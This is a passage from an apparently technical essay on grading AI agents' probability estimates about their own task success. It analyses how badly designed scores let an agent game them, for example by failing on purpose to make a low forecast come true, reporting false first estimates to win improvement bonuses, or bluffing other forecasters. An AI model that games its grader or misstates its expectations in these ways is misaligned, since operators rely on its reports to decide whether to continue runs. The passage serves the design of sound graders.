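A more serious failure comes from dividing by the length of the run. Sempere and Lawsen found it in the rule then used by Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two public forecasting sites. In their example, a question has a 10 percent chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. The forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and 0 from then on. If the answer is "yes", those two weeks make up the whole score, but if it is "no" they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected loss is

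0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is smallest at r = 0.74. Someone who believes 10 percent does best by saying 74.

Forecasts on one Good Judgment Open question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, started out suspiciously high. One question is weak evidence, and Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone deliberately inflated their numbers. The company that runs the site told them it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during an earlier US government tournament, where the other participants voted against correcting it.

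The same flaw is likely in agent evaluations, because successful runs often stop as soon as the tests pass and failed ones use up the budget. Suppose successes take 20 steps and failures take 100, and the grader averages over the steps of each run. An early estimate has a weight of 1/20 if the run succeeds and 1/100 if it fails. For an agent that believes p, the best report is

r = (p/20) / (p/20 + (1 − p)/100),

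which is 0.68 when p is 0.3. If failures are the short runs, say because the agent crashes, the best report drops to 0.08. Early ending does no harm to honesty when it has nothing to do with the outcome, as with a random power cut, since both weights then change by the same factor.

Scoring estimates at fixed percentages of the finished run is worse still if the agent reports at every step. Its estimate at step 5 counts as the 25 percent estimate only if the run lasts 20 steps, and in this example all such runs succeed. The agent therefore gets the best score by reporting 1 at step 5, whatever it believes.

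The remedy is to keep the weights from the original schedule. With a budget of 100 steps, each step has a weight of 1/100 even if the run stops at step 20. Metaculus does the equivalent by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as 0, and it says that weights must at least "be decided in advance". Some users find this confusing because a correct forecast on a question that resolves quickly earns little.

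A grader who copies the Metaculus rule has to remember that a score of zero on Metaculus means a coin-flip forecast, whereas a Brier loss of zero means a perfect one. If agents can stop their own runs, an uncertain agent can avoid further Brier losses by giving up. Scoring gains over a coin flip instead, 0.25 − (r − Y)², removes that incentive but gives an agent certain of failure a reason to continue, since it can gain 0.25 at each remaining checkpoint. It is safer to have the operator or a fixed rule determine when a run ends.

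### Agents that can change the result

An agent forecasting its own work can fail on purpose to make its forecast come true, whereas a weather forecaster can't change the weather. Suppose the agent would succeed 60 percent of the time if it tried. If it is judged only by the Brier score, its expected penalty is 0.24 when it tries and honestly reports 60 percent, but zero when it reports 0 percent and deliberately fails.

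Adding a reward b for success can correct this. Once the agent has reported r, success is worth b − (1 − r)² and failure is worth −r², so success is better whenever b exceeds 1 − 2r. A reward above 1 is enough for every possible report. It doesn't change the incentive to report honestly, because b doesn't depend on r. A reward above 1 also works for several checkpoints if their weights add up to 1, though it has to be higher if effort has a downside for the agent.

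Bacon and colleagues worked out the corresponding condition for completion times. If a worker predicts 6 hours, could finish in 4, and loses the squared error, finishing promptly costs 4 points and dawdling until hour 6 costs none. They characterise the scores that elicit the expected time and also never reward delay. For tasks of up to 10 hours, with prediction m and actual time x, one such score is

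2mx − m² − 20x.

The worker now gets −68 for finishing in 4 hours and −84 for stretching the job to 6. Reporting the expected time still gives the best average score.

The report can also change the outcome, even if the agent always does its best. For example, if a supervisor gives more help to runs that look promising, the chance of success might be 0.4 + 0.5r, where r is the reported chance. The only honest report is then 0.8, because reporting 0.8 makes the chance of success 0.8, and its expected Brier score is 0.16. Reporting 1 raises the chance of success to 0.9 and improves the expected score to 0.10, even though the report is 10 points too high.

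Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem in general. In their simulations with a simple model, the best-scoring reports were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. They show that when a report's influence is bounded, rules for yes-or-no outcomes can bring the best-scoring report as close to honest as desired, but that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs rules that remove the incentive in a model where the user can audit the expert.

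An agent may also care what people do with its estimate. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) analyses an expert who has a stake in the decision that follows from the forecast, as an agent would if it preferred not to be stopped. A payment that offsets the stake can restore honesty, but the decision maker has to know how large the stake is, and nobody knows that for an AI agent. The cleaner option is to choose a random sample of runs, hide their estimates from everyone who could act on them, and measure accuracy in those runs.

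The proof can also fail when agents compete. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that most real forecasting settings rank people and reward only those at the top, which encourages misreporting. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's simulations of a five-question tournament, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities raised its chance of finishing in the top three from 13.5 to 17.3 percent by distorting two forecasts. A developer who keeps whichever of 30 models scores best on five long tasks favours exaggeration in the same way. Scoring many more tasks reduces the effect.

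### Judging early estimates by what was predictable

Weighting the first estimate may seem unfair because the agent could not have known what would happen at step 20. Schuler and colleagues go further and argue that weights should rise over time. The information available at each date limits accuracy, so they treat a late error, made when forecasting is easier, as better evidence of poor foresight than an early one. They add that a forecaster who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at first.

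Their preferred weights grow in proportion to time, which would give the failed run a score of 0.034. In data on 9,694 people and 498 geopolitical questions, these weights gave "superforecasters", the top 2 percent, better scores than the alternatives did. This is only limited support for the method, because good forecasters also update regularly, and heavier late weights favour people who keep up with the news. Short training sessions and ordinary teamwork seemed to improve foresight under the plain Brier score but not under the rising weights.

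For agents, weights that rise over a run give most of the credit to late estimates, where tracking is easiest. Early luck is a problem, but averaging over many runs deals with it without shifting weight to the end. Rewarding the agent for improving on its first estimate would not help, because it could then gain by starting with a bad one.

A better answer to the charge of unfairness is to compare each estimate with what was predictable at that time. If b_k is the tracking baseline's estimate at checkpoint k, the agent's gain is

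Σ w_k [(b_k − Y)² − (r_k − Y)²].

The agent's reports don't affect the baseline's loss, so subtracting the agent's loss from the baseline's leaves honest reporting optimal. Suppose 90 percent of runs on similar tasks succeed, and the baseline and the agent both say 0.9 at the start. When a run fails, both lose 0.81, and the agent's gain is zero. If only 60 percent succeed and the baseline says 0.6, the agent's 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.33 against the baseline's 0.24, and the difference of 0.09 is a fair penalty for overconfidence.

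Metaculus makes a similar adjustment with its Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. A hard question lowers everyone's raw score, but the average Peer score is always zero.

The baseline must use only information the agent could have had. In one test before training, Hathidara's agent gave a first estimate of exactly 0.50 on all 64 tasks, with no feedback yet to go on, so its Brier score on those estimates was 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster who knew that about a fifth of runs succeed would have estimated 0.2, for a better expected score of 0.16. Penalizing the agent for that difference is fair only if it had some way of knowing its own success rate. The grader can either put that rate in the prompt or leave it out of the baseline.

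## Why paying for improvement distorts estimates

A grader who wants to encourage learning might pay an agent for the improvement between its first estimate and its last. If r_0 is the initial commitment and r_T is the final estimate, the reward is the fall in Brier loss:

G = (r_0 − Y)² − (r_T − Y)².

This reverses the incentive for the first estimate. Its expected loss is still p(1 − p) + (r_0 − p)², where p is the agent's believed probability of success. Under G, the agent scores higher when that loss is larger, so p is the worst report it can give. The best report is 0 or 1, whichever is farther from p.

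| Belief p | Expected first loss if honest | Best first report under G | Expected first loss with that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 or 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.80 |

The agent is still rewarded for a low final loss, so it reports its last estimate honestly. After the resolution point that loss is almost zero, so an agent with an initial belief of 0.7 earns about 0.70 on average if it first reports 0, and 0.21 if it first reports 0.7. The gain from lying is p² or (1 − p)², whichever is larger, where p is the agent's true initial belief, so the most confident agents gain the most. An agent that is 95 percent sure of success would report that failure is certain, and an operator who believed it would cancel a task that was very likely to work. An operator who recognized the lie would learn only that the true belief was above 0.5.

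The same reversal happens with every strictly proper scoring rule, because an honest report has the lowest expected loss by definition. Logarithmic scores make the problem worse, because the loss is infinite when an agent gives the true answer a probability of zero. Even if the grader raises every report below 0.01 to 0.01, an agent that believes the probability is 0.7 can increase its expected first loss from 0.61 to 3.23 (in natural logarithms) by reporting 0.01.

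Even if every agent were honest, paying for improvement would not distinguish genuine updating from after-the-fact tracking. In the earlier example of 300 runs, agents A and B both start at 0.3 and finish at 0 or 1, so each improves by 0.21 on average, although only B had any information about the result before it appeared.

### Adding an improvement bonus to an honest score

A more cautious grader might keep the penalty for a bad first estimate and add a bonus for improving on it. Let F be the Brier loss of the first estimate and Z that of the last. With a weight of w on the first loss and a bonus of b for each point of improvement, the total loss is

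wF − b(F − Z) = (w − b)F + bZ.

The agent reports its first estimate honestly only if b is less than w. If b equals w, the first estimate has no effect on the total, so the agent has no reason to prefer one estimate over another. If b is greater than w, the agent goes back to reporting 0 or 1.

A safe bonus only moves weight from the early estimate to the late one, which the grader could do by setting the weights in advance. With w = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the total is 0.6F + 0.4Z.

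With several checkpoints, the grader might pay for each fall in loss from one checkpoint to the next. If the losses are ℓ_0, ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and ℓ_3, these falls add up to

(ℓ_0 − ℓ_1) + (ℓ_1 − ℓ_2) + (ℓ_2 − ℓ_3) = ℓ_0 − ℓ_3.

This is a telescoping sum, because the middle terms cancel. A bonus of 0.3 for every fall changes the earlier checkpoint weights from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. These are all still positive, so the agent doesn't gain by lying. A bonus of 0.5 makes the first weight −0.1, and the agent then gains by giving a false first estimate.

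A bonus for improvement during one stage of the run can make the agent lie midway through. If the grader gives a bonus of weight 0.5 only for improvement between the second and third checkpoints, the second estimate has a net weight of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The agent then reports honestly at the start but dishonestly at the second checkpoint, when an operator may be deciding whether to stop the run. A grader can avoid all these cases by checking that every estimate has a positive net weight.

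Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, use a reward that stays within this limit and scores answers rather than probabilities. They train a language model to answer a question, argue against its answer in a separate context, judge that argument, and then answer again. A correct first answer earns 1 point. A correct final answer also earns 1 point, or 2 if the first answer and the answer proposed in the counter-argument were both wrong.

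A model that knows the answer earns 2 points by giving it both times. If it deliberately gets the first answer wrong and then corrects it, it earns at most 2 points, and only 1 if the counter-argument proposed the right answer. (A correct ruling on the counter-argument adds 0.4 either way.) Deliberate failure therefore never earns more, but it would if the first answer were worth much less. Abbasloo and Cheng also report that training on accuracy alone increasingly led models to abandon a correct answer and then recover it, which does not lower the reward if only the final answer counts.

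### Paying for movement

Rewarding an agent for how much it revises its beliefs can also go wrong, even when the agent is honest. The theory behind such a reward is that an agent that learns a lot will change its mind a lot. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a counterexample with sixteen equally likely possibilities, which four yes-or-no facts tell apart. An agent can either learn all four facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Its beliefs always follow correctly from the evidence, so its only choice is what to look at.

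If the agent learns everything at once, the probability of the true possibility rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen probabilities each fall by 1/16, so the absolute changes add up to 1.875. If it learns one fact at a time, each fact cuts the probabilities of half the remaining possibilities to zero and doubles the rest, for a total change of 1, so the agent earns 3 after three facts.

| Reward | Four facts at once | Three facts one by one |
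|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.875 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes | 0.9375 | 0.4375 |
| Information gained, in bits | 4 | 3 |

An agent rewarded for absolute changes in its estimates prefers to get less information over more steps. On a coding task, it might run three small tests when it would have learned more from one complete test. This reward does not always fail. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, the agent can check at the start whether an alarm will ever ring, and rewarding either absolute or squared changes favours checking.

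Squared changes work better here because their expected values telescope. For an honest agent with correct beliefs c_0, c_1, …, c_T about success,

E[Σ (c_t − c_{t−1})²] = E[c_T²] − c_0².

If the last estimate is always 0 or 1, the expected total squared movement equals p(1 − p), where p is the starting belief, however many steps the agent takes. (The same identity can be used to test whether revisions are rational.) This total is 0.21 for both A and B, so paying for squared movement gives B no credit for its early insight. Paying for absolute movement gives A 0.42 and B 0.50, but only because B moved in two stages. An agent that followed public results arriving in two parts would get the same amount as B.

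Neither measure is safe to use as a reward for stated estimates. An agent that alternates between 0 and 1 earns 1 point per revision under both measures, or 99 points over 100 estimates, without knowing anything about the task. An honest agent can expect at most 0.25 points in total from squared changes.

### When the starting point belongs to someone else

There is a well-known system that pays people for changing a forecast and still gets honest answers. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes market scoring rules, under which anyone can revise a single public forecast. A person who changes the forecast from r_{t−1} to r_t receives

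s(r_t) − s(r_{t−1}),

where s is a proper score for which higher is better. The payment can be negative, so people lose money if they make the forecast worse.

Hanson argues that this payment rule encourages honesty because the person reporting r_t cannot change r_{t−1}, and so can earn more only by improving the expected score of r_t. Suppose the score is the negative of the Brier loss, the public forecast is 0.4, and a trader believes 0.7. The trader expects to earn (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.09 by moving the forecast to 0.7, and less by moving it anywhere else.

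The payments also telescope. Whatever the number of traders, the sponsor of the market pays

Σ [s(r_t) − s(r_{t−1})] = s(r_T) − s(r_0).

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes this as each trader paying the previous trader's score, so the sponsor pays only the last trader's score. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that the sponsor therefore never pays twice for the same information.

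The improvement reward G has the same form, but the agent chooses r_0 and is not penalized for choosing it badly. In the market, a trader who believes 0.7 and first moves the forecast from 0.4 to 0 expects to lose 0.40. The trader then expects to gain 0.49 by correcting it to 0.7, for a total of 0.09, the same as moving straight to 0.7. Under G, an agent with the same belief can set r_0 to 0, correct it to 0.7, and expect the 0.49 gain without the 0.40 loss.

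A grader could restore that penalty by choosing the starting forecast, for example the success rate on similar tasks, and scoring every change from there, including the agent's first. The agent would then neither gain nor lose by lying early, because only its final estimate would affect its total score. To reward early honesty, the grader has to compare the agent's estimate at every checkpoint with a forecast the agent does not control, as with the tracking baseline in the previous section.

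*Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) notes that the market's guarantee of truthful reports also has a condition: each agent may report only once and must believe that the others are rational. An agent with a second turn may profit from bluffing. Suppose the trader who believes 0.7 first lowers the forecast from 0.4 to 0.3, for an expected loss of 0.07. Another trader takes this as evidence that the event is less likely and lowers the forecast to 0.1. The first trader then raises it to 0.7 and expects to gain 0.36, for a net profit of 0.29, compared with 0.09 for moving directly from 0.4 to 0.7. An operator who lets several agents revise a shared forecast should therefore give each agent only one turn.

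Another safe starting point is the belief of a different model. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns to persuade a second model whose weights stay fixed. After each exchange, the researchers ask the second model three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal. They subtract the probability of "no" from that of "yes", average the result over the questions to get a belief B_t, and give the persuader a reward of (B_t − B_{t−1})/2. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to (B_T − B_0)/2. The persuader can't lower B_0, because the researchers measure it before the persuader says anything.

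The model trained with these payments won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of test conversations, compared with 35.8 percent for the best version trained on final outcomes alone. The design protects only the starting point, because the persuader earns as much for winning support for a bad proposal as for a good one.

Similar rewards are now used to train research agents, but they differ in which model's probabilities they measure. *CIGPO* (2026) rewards an agent when the text it reads raises the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to the correct answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) instead uses the probabilities of the model being trained. It treats each measurement as a constant during the update, so training does not directly adjust those probabilities to raise the reward, but the starting probability still comes from the model being trained.

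In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) depart further from the safe case. They train models to play Twenty Questions, rewarding each rise in the model's own log-probability for the secret word and ignoring falls. These rewards do not telescope to the net change. If the log-probability rises by 1, falls by 1 and rises by 1 again, the model receives a total reward of 2 for a net gain of 1.

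A model with 4 billion parameters nonetheless found the word in 33.7 percent of test games when trained with the belief reward, compared with 24.4 percent without it, and the number of repeated questions also fell faster during training. Auzina and colleagues gave the belief reward a small weight next to the reward for winning, penalized extra turns, and got worse results when they made the weight too large. They also calculated the model's belief from its token probabilities instead of asking the model to state it. This is good evidence that a modest reward of this kind can teach a model to ask better questions, but it gives little reason to reward stated estimates, which an agent can change at will.

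### Scoring revisions against human revisions

Yuan and colleagues built the comparison with human forecasters described earlier, called EvolveCast, from 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no Metaculus question and a news item, using only questions with at least 100 human forecasts. They treated new comments under a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for news from the week before, and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment. Each model gave one estimate as of the day the question appeared and another after seeing the news. If the model moved from p_0 to p_t and the crowd from h_0 to h_t, the main error is

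[(p_t − p_0) − (h_t − h_0)]².

The six models' stated probabilities matched the direction of the crowd's move (up, down or still) in 22 to 35 percent of cases, while random guessing would match it in 33 percent. The answer format may be partly responsible, because models answered on a scale from 1 to 10 and could move only in large steps, while the crowd could move by one percentage point. Asking directly for the direction raised one model's agreement from 34 to 49 percent. Giving the larger models all the news so far, instead of only the latest item, lowered their agreement.

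The crowd is a sensible reference if its forecasts are close to what a rational person would believe at the time. As evidence that they are, Yuan and colleagues say that roughly half of the observed frequencies on Metaculus fell within a 90 percent interval around perfect calibration. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because about 90 percent of the frequencies should fall within that interval if the crowd is perfectly calibrated.

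Comparing only the revisions also ignores the starting estimate. If the crowd moves from 0.60 to 0.65, a model that moves from 0.10 to 0.15 gets a perfect score. Another EvolveCast measure, the change in squared distance from the crowd, has the same flaw as G. A model that starts at 0 and then moves to 0.65 improves by 0.36, while a model that matches the crowd's estimates throughout shows no improvement. The models in this test were not rewarded for exploiting this flaw, but the measure would be dangerous in training.

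The comparison can also penalize foresight when the crowd only tracks events. Suppose a model estimates 0.8 from the start because it has noticed something the crowd has missed. The crowd starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 when the news comes out. The model has no reason to change its estimate, so EvolveCast marks its direction as wrong and gives it an error of 0.09. Similarly, if the reference on agent tasks were a supervisor who revised an estimate whenever a test failed, an agent that had expected the failure would look unresponsive.

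### Wanting to look like a quick learner

People face a similar temptation when others judge their ability by how they change their minds. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on a project and wants to seem a fast learner. The manager gives new information too much weight at first and later becomes too conservative, refusing to change investments when new information calls for it.

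Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, explains that observers infer how good a manager's information is from the size of each change. Early on, a large move away from what everyone expected suggests good information, and the manager has no reputation tied to that expectation. Later, a large change suggests that the manager's own earlier decisions were wrong. For example, someone whose evidence supports an estimate of 0.6 when everyone expects 0.5 might say 0.8, then stay near 0.8 when the evidence later supports only 0.4.

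In this model, as in Hanson's market, the starting point comes from someone else. The manager still exaggerates, because observers reward larger changes without knowing whether they were right. An independent starting point is therefore not enough, and payment must also depend on accuracy. A person or language model that reads an agent's log and gives high marks for "decisive updating" could create the same incentive.

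Rewarding consistency is no safer. In Li's model, a consultant gives an early report and a later one based on better information. If able consultants improve faster than mediocre ones, the mediocre consultant is more likely to defend a first report that now looks wrong, and a change of mind can be a sign of ability. If mediocre consultants improve faster, both types repeat their first report, so the second report is useless.

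Li also asks whether an employer should collect one report or two. A single final report removes the pressure to look consistent but loses the early information. Collecting two reports at the end does not recover that information, because the consultant gives the latest view twice. The employer has to collect the first report when the consultant first forms a view. Early reports are worth the distortion when the decision depends on a very precise estimate. The employer faces this dilemma because pay in this model cannot depend on accuracy, so a grader who can check whether the agent succeeded does not face it.

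## Asking the agent in advance how much it expects to learn

Two agents start the same task, and both put their chance of success at 0.5. One expects to know within an hour whether its approach works, while the other expects to stay at 0.5 until the final test. Suppose success is worth $10 and the run costs $1 for the first hour and $6 for the rest. Running the second agent to the end loses $2 on average. With the first, the operator can pay for one hour and continue only if the approach works, for an average gain of 0.5 × (10 − 6) − 1 = $1.

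Scoring each estimate at its own checkpoint doesn't reveal this difference in advance. A rational agent's first estimate is the average of the later estimates it expects to have, and that average is 0.5 for both agents. An agent's beliefs about its own future estimates are called second-order beliefs. In *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, Chambers and Lambert (2021) worked out payments that make it best for a forecaster to report such beliefs honestly. These payments depend only on the forecaster's reports and the final outcome.

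### A choice that reveals expected learning

In the opening example, a person about to take a pass-fail test gets two offers. One is $6 for certain. The other is a choice, made after taking the test but before seeing the result, between a bet that pays $10 for a pass and one that pays $10 for a fail.

Suppose someone thinks a pass is 50 percent likely. If they expect to learn nothing from taking the test, the later choice is worth $5 to them, so they take the sure $6. If they expect to know the result by then, the later choice is worth $10, so they wait. If their chance of learning the result is a, the later choice is worth 5 + 5a dollars, so waiting is better when a is above 0.2. Offering different sure amounts would give a more precise estimate of a.

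### The first protocol, step by step

The simplest protocol assumes that by some set date the agent will either have learned the outcome for certain or have learned nothing.

1. At the start, the agent reports its chance of success, p, and the chance a that it will have learned the outcome by the set date.
2. On that date, it reports a new estimate, q.
3. Once the outcome Y is known, the grader draws a fallback payment z at random between 0 and 1.
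4. The agent receives 1 − (p − Y)² for its first estimate. It also receives either z or the later score, 1 − (q − Y)². The grader picks whichever should have looked better at the start to an agent with the reported p and a.

To make that choice, the grader has to know what the later score is worth on average. If the agent learns the outcome, it reports q = Y and scores 1. If it learns nothing, it repeats p and has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p). The expected later score is therefore

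a × 1 + (1 − a)[1 − p(1 − p)] = 1 − (1 − a)p(1 − p).

For p = 0.5 this gives:

| Chance of learning fully, a | Expected later score | The grader pays z instead if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | z is above 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | z is above 0.875 |
| 1 | 1 | never |

Suppose an agent with p = 0.5 expects to learn nothing but reports a = 1. The grader then always pays the later score, which averages 0.75, so the agent misses every fallback payment between 0.75 and 1. A quarter of draws fall in that range, and the agent loses an average of 0.125 on each, so the lie lowers its expected payment by about 0.03. An agent that expects to learn everything but reports a = 0 loses the same amount, because it sometimes gets a fallback payment when it could have scored 1.

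The grader has to draw z after the agent reports q, because an agent that already knew it would receive z would have no reason to report q honestly.

The random draw can also be replaced by its average. If m is the expected later score implied by the reported p and a, the average payment is

1 − (p − Y)² + m[1 − (q − Y)²] + (1 − m²)/2.

An agent that claims it expects to learn more raises m, which gives the later score more weight and reduces the fixed payment at the end of the formula. Chambers and Lambert note that a score without random draws may suit evaluating learning models, because the draws would only add noise.

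### Forecasting a range of later estimates

Agents rarely learn either everything or nothing. In the earlier example, agent A was still at 0.3 at step 1, while agent B had moved to 0.8 in a third of runs and to 0.05 in the rest. Suppose both agents know at the start that their estimates will behave this way. The general protocol asks each agent for a full probability distribution F over its later estimate P.

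The grader then draws an early payment u and a late payment z, each between 0 and 1. The agent can take u immediately, or wait and choose between z and a bet that pays 1 if the run succeeds. The agent will pick the better of the two, so waiting is worth E[max(z, P)]. The grader uses the reported F to make the early choice for the agent.

When z is 0.3, waiting is worth 0.30 to agent A and ⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.47 to agent B. If u is 0.4, A should take it and B should wait. But a single value of z is not enough to identify F, because an agent with a 79 percent chance of learning the outcome for certain would also value waiting at 0.47. When z is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.85 to that agent and 0.80 to B.

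A small increase in z raises the value of waiting in proportion to the chance that the agent will end up taking z. The values of waiting for every z therefore determine the whole distribution, and any false report leads to the wrong choice for some draws. In practice, an agent could report the probabilities of a few ranges. If all its reported cumulative probabilities are within 0.1 of its true ones, it loses at most 0.005 on average. Small errors therefore do little harm, but the agent also has little incentive to be exact.

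The two agents in the opening example differ mainly in when they expect to learn the outcome. In another version of the protocol, the agent also reports the probability G that it will have learned the outcome by each date, and the grader picks a date at random. If an agent starts at 0.5 and expects to learn the outcome fully before the end, waiting until the chosen date is worth 0.5 + 0.25G when z is 0.5. At the one-hour mark, that is 0.75 for the early learner and 0.50 for the late one.

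A simpler method works for forecasts of time or cost if all the quantities follow bell curves. The agent states in advance the squared error it expects at each date. The grader then picks a date and a penalty at random. If the penalty is smaller than the error the agent stated for that date, the grader applies the penalty. Otherwise, the grader applies the actual squared error. Token use is probably too skewed for this method unless the agent forecasts the logarithm of the token count.

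Several rounds of learning are harder to handle. In the first hour, an agent might discover only that the project has good tests, which means it will know much more after the second hour. Its estimate stays at 0.5, but its second-order belief has changed. Chambers and Lambert prove that adding one more choice to the protocol is not enough to distinguish some beliefs of this kind, but that a richer random set of choices is. Their *Supplement to "Dynamic Belief Elicitation"* (2021) gives a short algorithm for calculating the payments and uses random deadlines when information may arrive at any time.

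### Why scoring the forecast against the later estimate fails

A grader could more simply score the agent's forecast against its later estimate, and the later estimate against the outcome, but the agent could then adjust the later estimate to fit the forecast.

Suppose an agent starts at 0.5 and correctly says that its later estimate will average 0.5. New evidence then raises its belief to 0.9. If its total loss is (0.5 − q)² + (q − Y)², where q is the later estimate it reports and Y is the outcome (0 or 1), it minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0.7, halfway between the forecast and its real belief. Moving the report from 0.90 to 0.89 adds only 0.0001 to the expected loss on the outcome but reduces the loss on the forecast by 0.0079. The agent would therefore understate the revisions that a grader most wants to see.

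Chambers and Lambert prove that no payments of this form work, whatever scores the grader uses for the two parts. In their own protocols, the reported forecast changes how much the later score counts, but the grader never checks the later estimate against the forecast.

The simple method does work when one person makes the forecast and another gives the later estimate, because the forecaster can't change what the other person reports. A second copy of a model could therefore forecast how far the working agent's estimates will move, as long as training doesn't reward the two copies jointly.

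Ordinary scores are also enough when the grader can see the evidence that arrives, because the grader can then score the conditional estimates the agent committed to at the start. The Chambers and Lambert protocols are needed when only the agent sees the evidence, or when the agent interprets it in its own way. Much of what an agent knows beyond the visible results is probably evidence of this kind.

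### Late learners and false claims of foresight

Suppose an agent says at the start that it expects to learn nothing before the tests run. Its estimated chance of success stays at 0.3 until they fail, then drops to 0.02. The agent learned late but was honest about it, and the operator knew from its forecast not to expect an early warning. If the agent later claims that it saw the failure coming at step 1, both its forecast and its estimate at step 1 contradict the claim.

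Another agent might forecast that its estimate will be either 0.8 or 0.05 by step 1, yet stay at 0.3 in run after run until the tests finish. It expected to learn earlier than it did. A grader can check for this over many runs by comparing the agent's actual Brier loss at step 1 with the much lower loss its forecast implied.

Chambers and Lambert also suggest checking where each later estimate falls within the distribution the agent gave in advance. If later estimates land too often at the extremes, either the agent expected to learn less than it did, or it overreacts to new evidence. Over many runs, the accuracy of the later estimates can help separate these explanations.

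An agent can accurately forecast how much it will learn without having any foresight. Agent A can truthfully say that it will know the outcome at step 2, because everyone watching will know it then too. The forecast therefore has to cover what the agent will learn by a set date before the result is visible, and the grader still needs to compare the agent with a baseline that only tracks visible results.

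### When the agent can change what it learns

Chambers and Lambert assume that the forecaster has coherent beliefs, wants the payment and cannot affect the outcome. Agents break the last assumption. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, study when one can pay people for honest answers about a decision without changing the decision. Their main condition is that the question must be aligned with the task's reward. A question about the expected reward always meets this condition.

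For an agent rewarded only for success, the expected reward is proportional to the chance of success. The reward rule also matters. Under one rule, the grader draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If the agent's report is at least z, the agent wins a prize when the run succeeds. Otherwise, it wins the prize with probability z. An honest agent with a chance p of success then wins with probability (1 + p²)/2, which rises with p. If trying gives a 60 percent chance of success, the agent wins 68 percent of the time by trying and 50 percent by reporting 0 and failing on purpose. This rule is equivalent to the Brier score plus one point for success, the kind of bonus described earlier as a remedy for deliberate failure.

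Asking about thresholds can change behaviour even under this rule. Pęski and Stewart imagine a test that asks the same question four times, with four possible answers. Suppose a student gives one answer a 40 percent chance of being right and the others 20 percent each. Repeating the favourite earns 1.6 marks on average but leaves a 60 percent chance of zero. Giving four different answers guarantees exactly one mark. A student rewarded for being confident of scoring at least one mark may therefore give four different answers. Asking a coding agent how likely it is to pass at least 80 percent of its tests could distort its work in a similar way.

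The results for tasks with several stages are stricter. In slides titled *Nondistortionary elicitation of beliefs in dynamic problems*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) distinguish three cases:

| What early actions affect | Questions safe to reward at the start | Questions safe to reward midway |
|---|---|---|
| Neither information nor outcome | Expected reward and a wide range of questions about later beliefs | Questions unaffected by the agent's actions, and the later stage's reward if the stages' rewards simply add up |
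| How much the agent learns | Expected reward, and the odds of events it can't influence | None |
| The outcome | Expected reward only | None |

A coding agent usually belongs in the last row, because its early actions affect both what it learns and whether it succeeds. Rewarding it for stating how much it expects to learn, or for the estimates it gives midway, can therefore change how it works.

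Rewarding an agent for accurate later estimates makes information more valuable to it. If its current estimate is 0.5, learning the outcome early improves its expected later score by 0.25. It might therefore run a diagnostic that lowers its task reward by 0.1 and doesn't help it finish the task. Pęski and Stewart give the example of an oncologist who chooses between a blood test and a biopsy. Rewarding her for a forecast of whether she will prescribe chemotherapy can affect which test she orders.

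The standard in these results is high, because it requires that no distortion occur whatever the agent believes. Keeping the forecasting reward small relative to the task reward should limit the distortion. Another option, as before, is to question a second copy whose answers nobody acts on. But that copy can only forecast what it will learn from reading the log, which may differ from what the working agent learns.

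### Evidence from language models

No published trial appears to have tested the Chambers and Lambert protocols with language models. Barkan and colleagues asked models for their chances of success, and Yuan and colleagues measured revisions after news arrived, but neither asked how much the models expected to revise. *Value of Information* (2026) comes closer. Before asking a question, its agent estimates the question's value by assigning probabilities to what the user might want and simulating the possible answers. This calculates expected learning, but the agent receives no payment that rewards an honest forecast of it.

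It is also unclear whether models have beliefs coherent enough for the protocols. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models either a record of coin tosses or a summary of the same counts, followed by new tosses. An ideal reasoner would treat the two forms as equivalent. In five of the six models they studied most closely, the two forms led to matching estimates at first, but the same 16 new tosses then moved one estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. Across all nine models, 64 old tosses had as much influence as 20 to 53 new ones when shown as a record, and as 9 to 151 when shown as a summary. When the models first wrote out the counts, the range narrowed to 58 to 67 for both forms. An agent's forecast of its own revisions may therefore depend heavily on how it has recorded its evidence, and asking it to write out that evidence first could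 help.

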